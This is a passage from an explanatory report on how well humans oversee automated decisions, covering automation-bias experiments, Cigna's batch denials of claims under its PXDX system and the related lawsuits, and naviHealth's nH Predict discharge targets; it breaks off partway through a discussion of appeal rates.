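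An obvious failure can make people more watchful for a while. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects with no visible sign. Participants fixed 12 of 24 of these defects when they came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These counts are small. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, so a reviewer's confidence that she checked properly is weak evidence that she did.

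### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by putting a 10-second countdown on half of the images. The table gives the average distance between participants' estimates and the true percentage.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| With AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

The countdown made unaided estimates worse. With AI, the difference was not statistically significant, and harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each. But when participants followed the software into a mistake, they ended up further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Participants also gave the software more weight under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (copying it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

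The table also has a result that favours quick review, since participants with AI and 10 seconds had a smaller average error than participants with no AI and no countdown. However, pathologists routinely make this kind of estimate by eye, so a short look fits the task, whereas checking whether a patient's history justifies a refusal requires reading.

Other experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven publications as robust evidence that people under time pressure rely more on external tools. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which participants were more likely to accept an AI recommendation when they had longer to decide.

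The conflict may be partly because participants in that second experiment made their own decisions before seeing the AI's, so those who ran out of time could keep their own answers. In sign-off, reviewers see the machine's proposal before they decide, and they usually keep it if they run out of time.

More time does not guarantee better checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to accept more of the AI's wrong answers.

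### What improves a short review

A tool that finds the relevant evidence can make review faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested one on debt cases in which a court may rule for the creditor because the debtor never responded. The reviewer must check that the filings meet a list of requirements, and the tool cited the filings for each requirement. Compared with unaided reviewers, people using it made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed, 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and 47% fewer about the last payment date and whether the claim was too old. They were also about 24% to 34% faster.

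Citations make the sensitivity curve rise sooner because the reviewer spends less time searching. UnitedHealthcare's tool for pointing clinicians to evidence could do the same if it finds the right passages. A reviewer who reads only what the tool cites will still miss errors that appear only elsewhere in the file.

Explanations have helped less. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions more often when it explained them, but much of the increase came on predictions that were wrong, and overall accuracy did not change. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or over-reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending. A reviewer can check a citation against the file, whereas a fluent argument gives her more to read and may be just as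 fluent when its conclusion is false.

The evidence on forced delays is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a failed attempt to get people to find rare targets more often by slowing their responses. Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift in threshold. A delay stops a reviewer from clicking immediately, but she may not spend the extra seconds examining the case.

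Making targets more common for short periods, with feedback, helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. Planted test cases use a similar idea, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that they make people less likely to miss rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards also made people less likely to neglect rare targets.

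Experience gives some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
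|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at different experience levels performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so an employer who looked only at those cases would see little reason to pay for experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating more than twice as often as the beginners, but were still wrong more than half the time.

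### From the laboratory to the job

Some experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace, who had no stake in the result and tried to finish as many tasks as possible. All four studies that found no bias used experts working on tasks from their own field. The bias was much weaker in studies that found it among experts doing realistic tasks.

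A medical director at an insurer has the expertise of the second group, but a time quota gives her some of the incentives of the first. Using experts as subjects in an experiment therefore isn't enough to show how they would behave under a productivity target.

Laboratory conditions can also make detection look easier than it is at work. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases and the doctors in Pakistan in three of six, which are high error rates for a system that an organisation has chosen to rely on. Rosbach and colleagues point out that real time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting, while their participants faced a countdown on single images. Those participants could spend ten seconds on an image without worrying about a backlog.

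These experiments also put no one's job at risk, so participants lost nothing by objecting to an AI's answer. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that people set their threshold partly by the consequences they expect from being right or wrong. A Cigna doctor who disagreed with a nurse's draft refusal put her productivity score at risk. She might suspect an error and approve the refusal anyway, which an experiment that rewards only accuracy would not reveal.

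To measure how a quota affects such doctors, researchers would need to give them realistic claims with known answers, at their normal pace and with their normal targets. None of these experiments did that, so the laboratory results don't provide a detection rate for a 1.2-second insurance review.

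## Batch denial of claims at Cigna

The 1.2-second figure comes from PXDX, a process Cigna built more than a decade ago to check bills for cheap, common tests and treatments after patients have had them. Software compares two codes on the bill, and when they don't match, a medical director signs the denial, usually in a batch with many others.

### From the bill to the refusal letter

A doctor who bills an insurer enters one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list that pairs each procedure with the diagnoses for which it considers that procedure medically necessary. Vitamin D tests have more than 200 accepted diagnosis codes, according to Cigna's public statement on the process. If the codes on the bill match the list, the software pays the claim without anyone reviewing it.

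If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records at this point, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even the patient's race and gender. The director signs a batch of refusals electronically. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former doctor said. The patient then gets a letter with the director's signature saying the test was not medically necessary. The treating doctor can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code, or the patient can appeal.

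Alan Muney, whose team built the system, told ProPublica that PXDX claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Cigna says its medical directors do review claims where codes don't match. When ProPublica asked whether PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company called that description "incorrect" but declined to elaborate.

If the former employees are right, the doctors lacked information as well as time. The software had already compared the codes, so a doctor who saw little else could do little more than repeat the comparison. She might recognize that a diagnosis missing from the list justified the test, but only if she thought about each pair of codes. Even with an extra minute, she could not have learned from the same screen that the office had entered the wrong diagnosis or that the patient had symptoms the code left out.

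### Nick van Terheyden's blood test

Van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test in autumn 2021 confirmed it. Early in 2022 Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the test, saying it was not medically necessary. According to company records, the medical director who signed the denial letter rejected roughly 60,000 claims in a single month that year.

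He appealed, and in April another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. This reasoning is circular, since a patient normally needs the test to find out he has a deficiency. Van Terheyden then used his right to an external review. In late June, seven months after the test, a doctor at MCMC, an independent review company, read his medical record and found the test "medically necessary and appropriate". Cigna eventually paid.

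Cigna has a medical reason for limiting these tests. It cites research by the American Board of Internal Medicine, which found that vitamin D testing does not improve or change treatment for patients without a relevant diagnosis. A rule based on that research could be right for most patients but wrong for a man with bone pain whose doctor suspects a deficiency. ProPublica does not report which diagnosis code was on van Terheyden's bill. His condition may have been missing from Cigna's list, or his doctor's office may have picked a code that described it badly, and someone who read his record could have caught either problem.

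The failed appeal also suggests that a longer review is not always enough to correct a mistaken denial. The doctor who handled the appeal cited van Terheyden's records, so somebody had apparently consulted them, but the outside reviewer still rejected Cigna's conclusion.

One case can't show how often PXDX was wrong. Van Terheyden was also an unusual patient, since he was a doctor and persisted through two rounds of review over $350.

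### What the two-month figures show

The figure of more than 300,000 refusals comes from an internal Cigna spreadsheet that lists the number of cases each medical director handled, under the heading "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the numbers represent refusals. Three doctors accounted for most of the total in the first two months of 2022. The one who signed van Terheyden's letter had 121,000, another had more than 80,000, and a third had more than 63,000.

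The 1.2 seconds is an average over all these cases, not a timing of a doctor reading a claim. In a later article, ProPublica attributed the figure to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, but did not explain the calculation. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in a minute averages 1.2 seconds on each, whether she looks at one of them or none. The former doctor's estimate of 10 seconds for 50 comes to 0.2 seconds each, so the 1.2-second average may include time spent opening batches or occasionally looking at a claim.

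Even so, the average limits how much the doctors could have read. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. In that time, the doctors could have given four minutes, Cigna's allotment for a prior authorisation, to 1,500 claims, or one in 200, but only if they spent no time on the rest.

The case counts also provide a check that doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure. The table assumes that each doctor worked 320 hours in the two months, all on PXDX.

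| Medical director | Refusals in two months | Longest possible average per claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| The signer of van Terheyden's letter | 121,000 | 9.5 seconds |
| Another director | 80,000 | 14 seconds |
| Another director | 63,000 | 18 seconds |

If the busiest reviewer had worked 12 hours a day for all 59 days, she would have had 21 seconds per claim. So even if the 1.2-second figure is off by a factor of ten, nobody could have read the medical records behind most of these refusals, unless the case counts are also badly wrong or include something other than individual refusals.

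Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the entire paragraph containing the 300,000 and 1.2-second figures and offered none of its own, so it is unclear which figure it disputes, or by how much.

### What a refusal cost and what it saved

Muney, a former paediatrician, came to Cigna in 2010 to help find savings. He said his group had already built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. Cigna had paid for many cheap tests because an ordinary refusal could cost as much as the test. PXDX let Cigna refuse such claims for almost nothing each.

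In a 2014 presentation, Cigna officials estimated that adding autonomic nervous system testing to the PXDX list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. The test takes about an hour, needs no needles, and can show whether diabetes or an autoimmune disease has damaged a patient's nerves. At the time, Cigna paid every claim for it without review. The officials also expected "a negative customer experience" and possibly higher costs for patients, but Cigna added the test.

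The next table compares three ways of refusing those 17,800 claims, assuming that an ordinary refusal costs $200 and a doctor's time costs $300,000 a year.

| Method | Cost per claim | Cost per year | Net saving per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary process | $200 | $3.6 million | loss of $1.2 million |
| Four minutes of a doctor's time | $10 | $185,000 | $2.2 million |
| Batch signature at 1.2 seconds | 5 cents | $930 | $2.4 million |

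Muney was right that the ordinary process could cost more than it saved, but the middle row suggests that Cigna could have afforded some review. If a doctor had spent four minutes on each mismatch the software picked out, the company would still have kept more than 90% of the saving. The table leaves out the cost of getting records from the treating doctor, which might be considerable. Muney himself objected that reviewing each refusal would be an "administrative hassle".

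Muney also told ProPublica that PXDX had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". If every refusal saved $135, then 300,000 refusals every two months would save about $243 million a year, or $2.4 billion over a decade. This assumes that the nerve test was typical and that the volume stayed the same, so it only shows that his estimate is the right order of magnitude.

The savings also depend on most patients accepting the refusal. In one document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX decision, or 15,000 of the 300,000. The people suing Cigna allege that about 0.2% of refused claims in general are appealed, so the two figures may not measure the same thing (Hilton, 2024, *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*). At either rate, unless the treating doctor resubmits the bill, the batch signature is nearly always the last time anyone at Cigna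 deals with the claim.

Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PXDX, described the temptation this creates: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Cigna did not deny every claim, since it paid when the codes matched. Muney said the purpose was to stop paying for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and that everyone gains when health costs fall.

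### Cigna's reply

Cigna calls the reporting biased and full of errors. It says PXDX is a simple tool for paying doctors faster and covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. According to the company, the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it screens, and PXDX refusals make up less than 1% of Cigna's claims.

These percentages and the leaked figures can both be true. If the 300,000 refusals are the other 6%, PXDX screened about five million claims in two months. If they are also less than 1% of all claims, Cigna handled more than 30 million claims in that time, or at least 1.7 for each of its roughly 18 million members, which seems reasonable. Five million is a lot for 50 procedures, but it is possible if the list includes common blood tests. Cigna did not say which period its 94% covers, so the match could be partly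 luck.

The 94% figure doesn't help much in judging the doctors, because they had no part in those approvals. A better measure would be their override rate, the share of mismatched claims they decided to pay, but Cigna did not include it in its reply. A rate near zero would suggest that the doctors' signatures changed nothing, though it could also mean that the list was very accurate.

Cigna also can't have added the nerve test to the list to speed up payment, because it was already paying every claim for the test without review. Adding it could only lead to more denials. Howrigon made the same point about the whole system: "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't."

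Cigna is right that refusing a claim after treatment does not deny anyone care. It also says most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them for refused claims. But van Terheyden did get a bill, and Cigna officials had expected some patients to pay more for the nerve test. The company has not said how many patients end up paying.

Cigna says PXDX is sorting technology that matches codes and uses no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. Nothing in the reporting suggests machine learning, but a fixed procedure for sorting claims is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. The label matters little here, because a doctor who signs without checking gives no more protection against a list of codes than against a neural network. Elizabeth Edwards, a lawyer at the National Health Law Program, told Bloomberg Government for *AI, Algorithm-Based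 Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) that very simple programs cause much of the harm.

If the treating doctor resubmits the bill with an accepted diagnosis code, the software pays it. This quickly fixes a claim that was entered with the wrong code, but it doesn't help a patient whose real diagnosis isn't on the list of accepted codes. It also relies on a busy office doing more paperwork for a few hundred dollars. Cigna's doctors don't have to read the patient's record at any stage.

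Cigna says it largely based PXDX on the way Medicare handles such bills. When a bill lacks an appropriate diagnosis code, Medicare automatically refuses it on administrative grounds, without claiming that a doctor considered the patient, and the treating doctor can't discuss the decision with another doctor. Cigna presents its own process as more generous because a medical director reviews the mismatches and is available to talk. According to ProPublica, however, Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims without rejecting them on medical grounds. Cigna's letter told van Terheyden that his test was medically unnecessary, and in its 2025 court answer the company admitted using PXDX to decide whether services are medically necessary.

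Cigna also says that savings go to its clients, mainly employers and their staff, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims. ProPublica replied that its article had not claimed they did, and that Cigna had provided no evidence of how much it saved or passed on. Lower costs for employers could still help Cigna win their business.

In a court filing, Cigna (2024) also relied on Muney's statement that PXDX let it cheaply identify claims "that it had a right to deny". A glance at the billing code is enough when a health plan covers a test only for listed diagnoses, but Cigna's stated reason for refusing was medical necessity, which depends on the patient. The outside doctor in van Terheyden's case approved the test after reading about him.

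### The congressional inquiry

In 2023, after the first article, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for its documents on PXDX. The committee's chair, the Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers, requested every memo on whether the process was legal, the number of claims denied through it in total and by each medical director, and how often patients appealed and won. The legal memos may be revealing, because a former executive who helped conceive the program told ProPublica that he and others thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

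Rodgers pointed out that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. She argued that if the pattern was similar in Cigna's commercial plans, patients were paying for care that their insurance should cover. That is a large assumption, because prior authorisation involves different patients and more expensive care, and people probably choose to appeal the refusals that look most mistaken. The same data for PXDX, which she requested, would be much better evidence.

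Insurance regulators in California, Delaware and Washington state also said they wanted to look more closely at such practices, and a senior official at the US Department of Labor called them "very concerning". Two organisations that accredit health insurers opened investigations. Cigna said it welcomed the chance to explain PXDX to regulators and correct what it called mischaracterisations.

### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

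Suzanne Kisting-Leung and another woman filed a proposed class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna replied that none of the insurance claims in the lawsuit had gone through PXDX and that one of the women had never been its customer, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Some plaintiffs left and others joined, and the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) lists six.

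The plaintiffs sought the benefits that Cigna had refused to pay. They also alleged that using PXDX broke Californian law and violated Cigna's duty under ERISA, a federal law, to run their employers' health plans according to the plans' terms. Cigna asked the court to dismiss all the claims, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd partly agreed. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) contains one of the few judicial comments on a sign-off lasting about a second.

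Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs lost their claims about PXDX for lack of standing, because they could not show that the practice had harmed them. Dr Julie Kessel, a medical officer at Cigna, stated that whenever the company denies a claim through PXDX, it sends the patient and the treating doctor a separate letter listing the services, diagnosis codes and coverage policy. She said no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often hides its use of PXDX but gave the judge no evidence of that.

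Patients may therefore struggle to prove that a bulk process handled their claim. Paige Van Pelt, a Connecticut woman, withdrew a separate lawsuit in November 2023. According to Bloomberg Government, Cigna won another lawsuit after the plaintiff conceded that his claims had not gone through PXDX, although the judge ruled mainly on other grounds. In the same article, lawyer Henry Norwood said the letters could also hurt Cigna, because anyone who has one can prove that the company used PXDX.

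The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to payment. Kisting-Leung had quoted a Cigna coverage policy under which her ultrasound seemed to qualify, but the judge said that this was a guideline for deciding claims and not the plan itself. He gave the plaintiffs permission to try again.

The claim about Cigna's duty survived for the other three plaintiffs, who alleged that their policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that medical directors had made the decisions, because the plaintiffs' own complaint described doctors using PXDX to refuse claims in batches. Drozd assumed, without deciding, that he should apply the standard most favourable to Cigna and accept its reading of the plan unless the plain wording ruled it out.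 He found that the wording ruled out Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". He compared it to an overly literal reading of a disability plan in an earlier case, under which only someone practically unconscious would have counted as totally disabled.

A claim under California's unfair competition law survived for two plaintiffs. A state statute allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna again argued that its doctors made the decisions. Drozd replied that, if the allegations were true, PXDX made them and the doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, could not even oversee it.

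The qualification "if the allegations were true" is important because a judge considering a motion to dismiss decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim, not whether they are right, as Courthouse News explains. Drozd therefore took the 1.2-second figure from the complaint, which had taken it from ProPublica. He did consider evidence on standing, and Cigna won on that issue. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, by Hilton (2025), presents the ruling as good news for the company, while Bloomberg Government calls it a partial win for the plaintiffs.

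### The two cases in 2026

After the ruling, Cigna admitted that it had used PXDX on claims for drug tests for one plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, in 2016, and on claims for services for another, Abdulhussein Abbas, in 2023. It had denied some of those claims. The remaining dispute is therefore mainly about what Cigna's doctors did before signing.

A similar proposed class action, *Snyder v. Cigna*, began in federal court in Connecticut on 2 November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that an algorithm rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without proper review. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) records that by March 2024 Cigna had asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the plaintiffs relied on a misleading article and misunderstood the process.

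Lawyers are now gathering evidence for both cases together. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties to the California case filed on 24 August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Its witnesses were to testify only once for both lawsuits. The first Cigna representative testified in April 2026, and the parties scheduled the last for 13 to 15 October. By August, only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named plaintiffs in California.

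The plaintiffs now need the judge to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. Under the schedule that both sides proposed, their brief was due on 29 October 2026, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose it, and the plaintiffs have until 15 March to reply. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. PXDX's batch process could help the plaintiffs win certification, because doctors who signed refusals in batches presumably treated everyone in a batch alike. Cigna could answer that patients had different plans and different reasons for their tests.

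## Predicted discharge dates at UnitedHealth's naviHealth

Cigna's doctors reportedly had too little time to disagree with the software. Staff at naviHealth had more time, but reportedly risked their jobs if they disagreed too often. Managers expected them to keep patients' nursing home stays close to nH Predict's estimates. This is an **adherence target**, a goal for how closely staff decisions must match a machine's prediction.

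naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group bought it in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion, and it also works for Humana and many regional insurers. Together its clients cover more than 15 million people, about half of everyone in Medicare Advantage. Much of what is publicly known about its methods comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, whose 2023 series appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They relied on internal documents and on current and former employees, most of them anonymous.

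Even a few extra days in a nursing home are expensive. Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days after a three-day hospital stay. A Wisconsin lawyer who represents patients told STAT that her Medicare Advantage clients rarely get past 14 days before their insurer tries to stop paying.

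### From patient data to the end of payment

naviHealth first runs nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, to estimate what kind of care they will need. When the patient reaches a nursing home, a case manager runs it again. She enters the main diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, then answers questions from drop-down menus. How much trouble does the patient have eating with a spoon? Can he read and understand a newspaper? How much help does he need to get to the toilet?

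The software looks for similar patients in a database of about six million and produces a report with the expected hours of therapy, a length of stay and a target discharge date. One case manager entered the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. Within minutes the software estimated a stay of 17 days.

The case manager then follows the patient's progress. A training document told case managers to discuss the date on their first visit and again 24 to 48 hours before payment stopped. As the date approaches, the case manager either asks for more time or recommends ending payment, and a medical director makes the final decision. If the director decides to end payment, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage and can file a fast appeal with an outside contractor.

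The prediction is based on how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that people leave nursing homes for many reasons besides recovery. Some run out of money, and others have family who can look after them. Even a perfect average would be too short for patients who recover slowly, and a case manager can't know on the first day who will later catch pneumonia.

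naviHealth has published no study of how accurate the predictions are. It says the database includes other Medicare Advantage members but has declined to describe its contents further. If it includes stays that naviHealth itself cut short, those stays would pull later predictions down, and the software would seem more accurate than it was because staff had made its predictions come true.

### Three per cent, then one per cent

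In 2022, according to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the predicted length. In 2023 it lowered the target to less than 1%. Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

For a patient with a 17-day prediction, 1% is about four hours and the earlier 3% is about 12 hours. One extra night would put the stay almost 6% over, so a target that applied to each patient would have left the case manager no discretion.

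The target applied to an average, however. If *p* is the number of days predicted for a patient and *d* is the number of days the patient stayed, the case manager had to achieve

$$\frac{\sum_i (d_i - p_i)}{\sum_i p_i} < 1\%$$

In STAT's example, ten patients predicted to stay a total of 100 days could stay 101. A case manager could therefore keep one patient longer if others left early. The table shows how many extra days she could distribute if every patient had a 17-day prediction. The last two rows use the caseloads one case manager described, 27 patients in a usual week and 40 in a busy one.

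| Patients | Predicted days | Extra days at 3% | Extra days at 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 17 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 170 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 27 | 459 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 680 | 20.4 | 6.8 |

With 27 patients, she could give one person four extra days and everyone else almost none. Some patients needed far more. LeadingAge, a group representing nursing homes, told the Senate about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. At 1%, she would need about 94 patients with 17-day predictions to fit in those 16 days, unless some left early.

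Chance alone would also make many case managers miss the target. Suppose nH Predict is exactly right on average, stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure), and the case manager does not influence them. With 27 patients, she would exceed the 1% limit about 46% of the time. Over a year, with about 580 patients, she would exceed it about 30% of the time, compared with 6% under the old 3% limit. To meet the 1% target reliably, she would have to get some patients out sooner, even if the predictions were right on average.

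The 2022 and 2023 targets are hard to compare because the 2023 target included "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. If these stays counted at their actual length, a patient who went back to hospital on the third day of a predicted 17 would offset 14 extra days for other patients, and a case manager's numbers would improve when a patient got worse. The new target may then have been less strict than the drop from 3% to 1% suggests.

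Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said her supervisors applied the 1% target to her personally. A naviHealth spokesperson said the figure was based on company-wide data. A company-wide average would give individual case managers much more freedom, since thousands of other patients could offset one long stay. The documents support Lynch's account better. One listed the target among a case manager's own goals for 2023, and a presentation to a larger group tracked the monthly results of the case managers it covered. The documents don't show how often a missed target alone led to discipline.

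### Case managers and medical directors

A naviHealth case manager had the medical records and spoke to the patient, so she could often see that a predicted discharge date was wrong. In signal detection theory, a target for adhering to the predicted dates raises her threshold for objecting without changing her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell wrong dates from right ones.

Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. She recalled a 78-year-old man who, after knee surgery, could not climb the stairs to his home on his predicted discharge date. A manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. Medicare's rules did not seem to Lynch to support a longer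 stay, so the refusal to extend it may have been correct, but the instruction suggests how much the date mattered to her manager.

Other complaints concerned care that Medicare more clearly covers. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained that medical directors were ending payment for patients whom staff had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classifies as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", according to messages STAT reviewed. naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains medical directors to read every document in a case.

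If the supervisor was right, no one in the process met all the conditions for meaningful review. The case manager had the information but could not extend a stay, and the medical director who could extend it had not read what she wrote. A case manager worried about her performance numbers might also decide not to request more time, in which case the director might never learn that she disagreed. Lynch and two other former case managers said most of the requests they did make failed.

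Case managers at naviHealth were also short of time, although nobody reported a limit in seconds. One had 40 patients, which in a 40-hour week leaves an hour each for gathering records, attending meetings and calling families. She said it was impossible to process everything correctly. She could have saved time by agreeing with the predicted discharge date, which required less explanation than asking for an exception.

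### UnitedHealth's reply

naviHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage determinations. It describes the tool as a guide that helps families and carers plan for the patient's needs in the nursing home and afterwards. According to UnitedHealth, medical directors make every decision to refuse coverage, and they base it on Medicare's criteria. The company says the length-of-stay target is one of several measures of performance, that a missed target leads supervisors to look into the reasons, and that nobody applies it to an individual patient's care.

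Much of this is compatible with the former employees' accounts. The employees agree that a doctor made the final decision. Several also found the tool useful for understanding a patient's condition and objected only to how managers used it. A target for the average gives the person preparing the case a reason to recommend the predicted date, even though it doesn't set the discharge date for any one patient.

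The case of Frances Walter is harder to reconcile with the reply, because a doctor used the prediction as a reason to end her coverage. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a Wisconsin nursing home. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which had hired naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of care. This happened before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, so it is weak evidence about the later targets.

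A stay that ends close to the predicted date is weaker evidence, because a good prediction would often match the day a patient was ready to leave. naviHealth could help settle the question by publishing how often its medical directors approved stays beyond the predicted date and how often the patients' own doctors had asked for more time.

There is also a reasonable case for shorter stays. Nursing homes have long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, most people would rather be at home, and long stays carry a risk of infection. In a 2022 paper, the executive overseeing naviHealth and his co-authors reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care, which STAT estimated was worth several hundred million dollars a year to UnitedHealth. Those savings could come from cutting unnecessary days, necessary ones or both. Since 2024, Medicare's rules have barred insurers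 from ending a stay based on a prediction alone.

### The Senate investigation

In October 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published figures from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS that regulators had not previously collected. They cover prior authorisation for post-acute care (care in a nursing home, rehabilitation hospital or long-term care hospital after an illness or injury), so they show how often insurers refused to authorise admission, but are not a test of the target for how soon patients had to leave.

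UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled these requests. Its refusal rate for nursing homes alone rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, while its rate for all services barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. CVS's refusal rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable over the same period, so the increase was not simply an industry trend.

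The timing suggests that naviHealth's new role contributed more to the increase than the introduction of its software did. UnitedHealthcare has told a court that it began using nH Predict on 1 July 2019, but most of the increase came in 2021 and 2022, when naviHealth was taking over admission requests. UnitedHealthcare was also automating other parts of its review at the time, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of either change.

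According to company documents and public statements, only human reviewers could issue a final refusal. The subcommittee nevertheless warned that nurses and doctors might feel pressure to rubber-stamp a machine's recommendation, and asked Medicare to tighten its rules against undue influence. It also found a January 2022 presentation in which a case manager "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. This goes beyond helping a family plan, because the choice of placement affects what the insurer has to pay for.

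The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published newer figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. naviHealth handled half of the requests for nursing homes and refused 14% of those. Insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11%, and other contractors refused 9%. naviHealth's patients may have differed from the others, so the gap alone does not prove that its reviews were stricter.

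naviHealth refused far more requests for other facilities, with rates of 73% for long-term care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Yet the company has said in a sworn declaration that it does not use nH Predict for either. If so, its highest refusal rates have some other cause.

One possible cause is a set of internal rules that, until November 2023, barred naviHealth's frontline clinicians from approving nursing care for most people who already lived in nursing homes. The clinicians had to send those requests to medical directors, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee who spoke to STAT. naviHealth rejected that description and said it sent complex cases to doctors because they needed a doctor's expertise. It dropped the rules after what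 it called a standard review. HHS OIG found that in June 2024 insurers and their contractors still refused 40% of such requests from nursing home residents, compared with 11% from everyone else.

### The arithmetic of appeals

Appeals are the main way to find out whether a refusal was wrong, but most patients never file one. The share of all denials that appeals reverse is

$$C = A \times R$$

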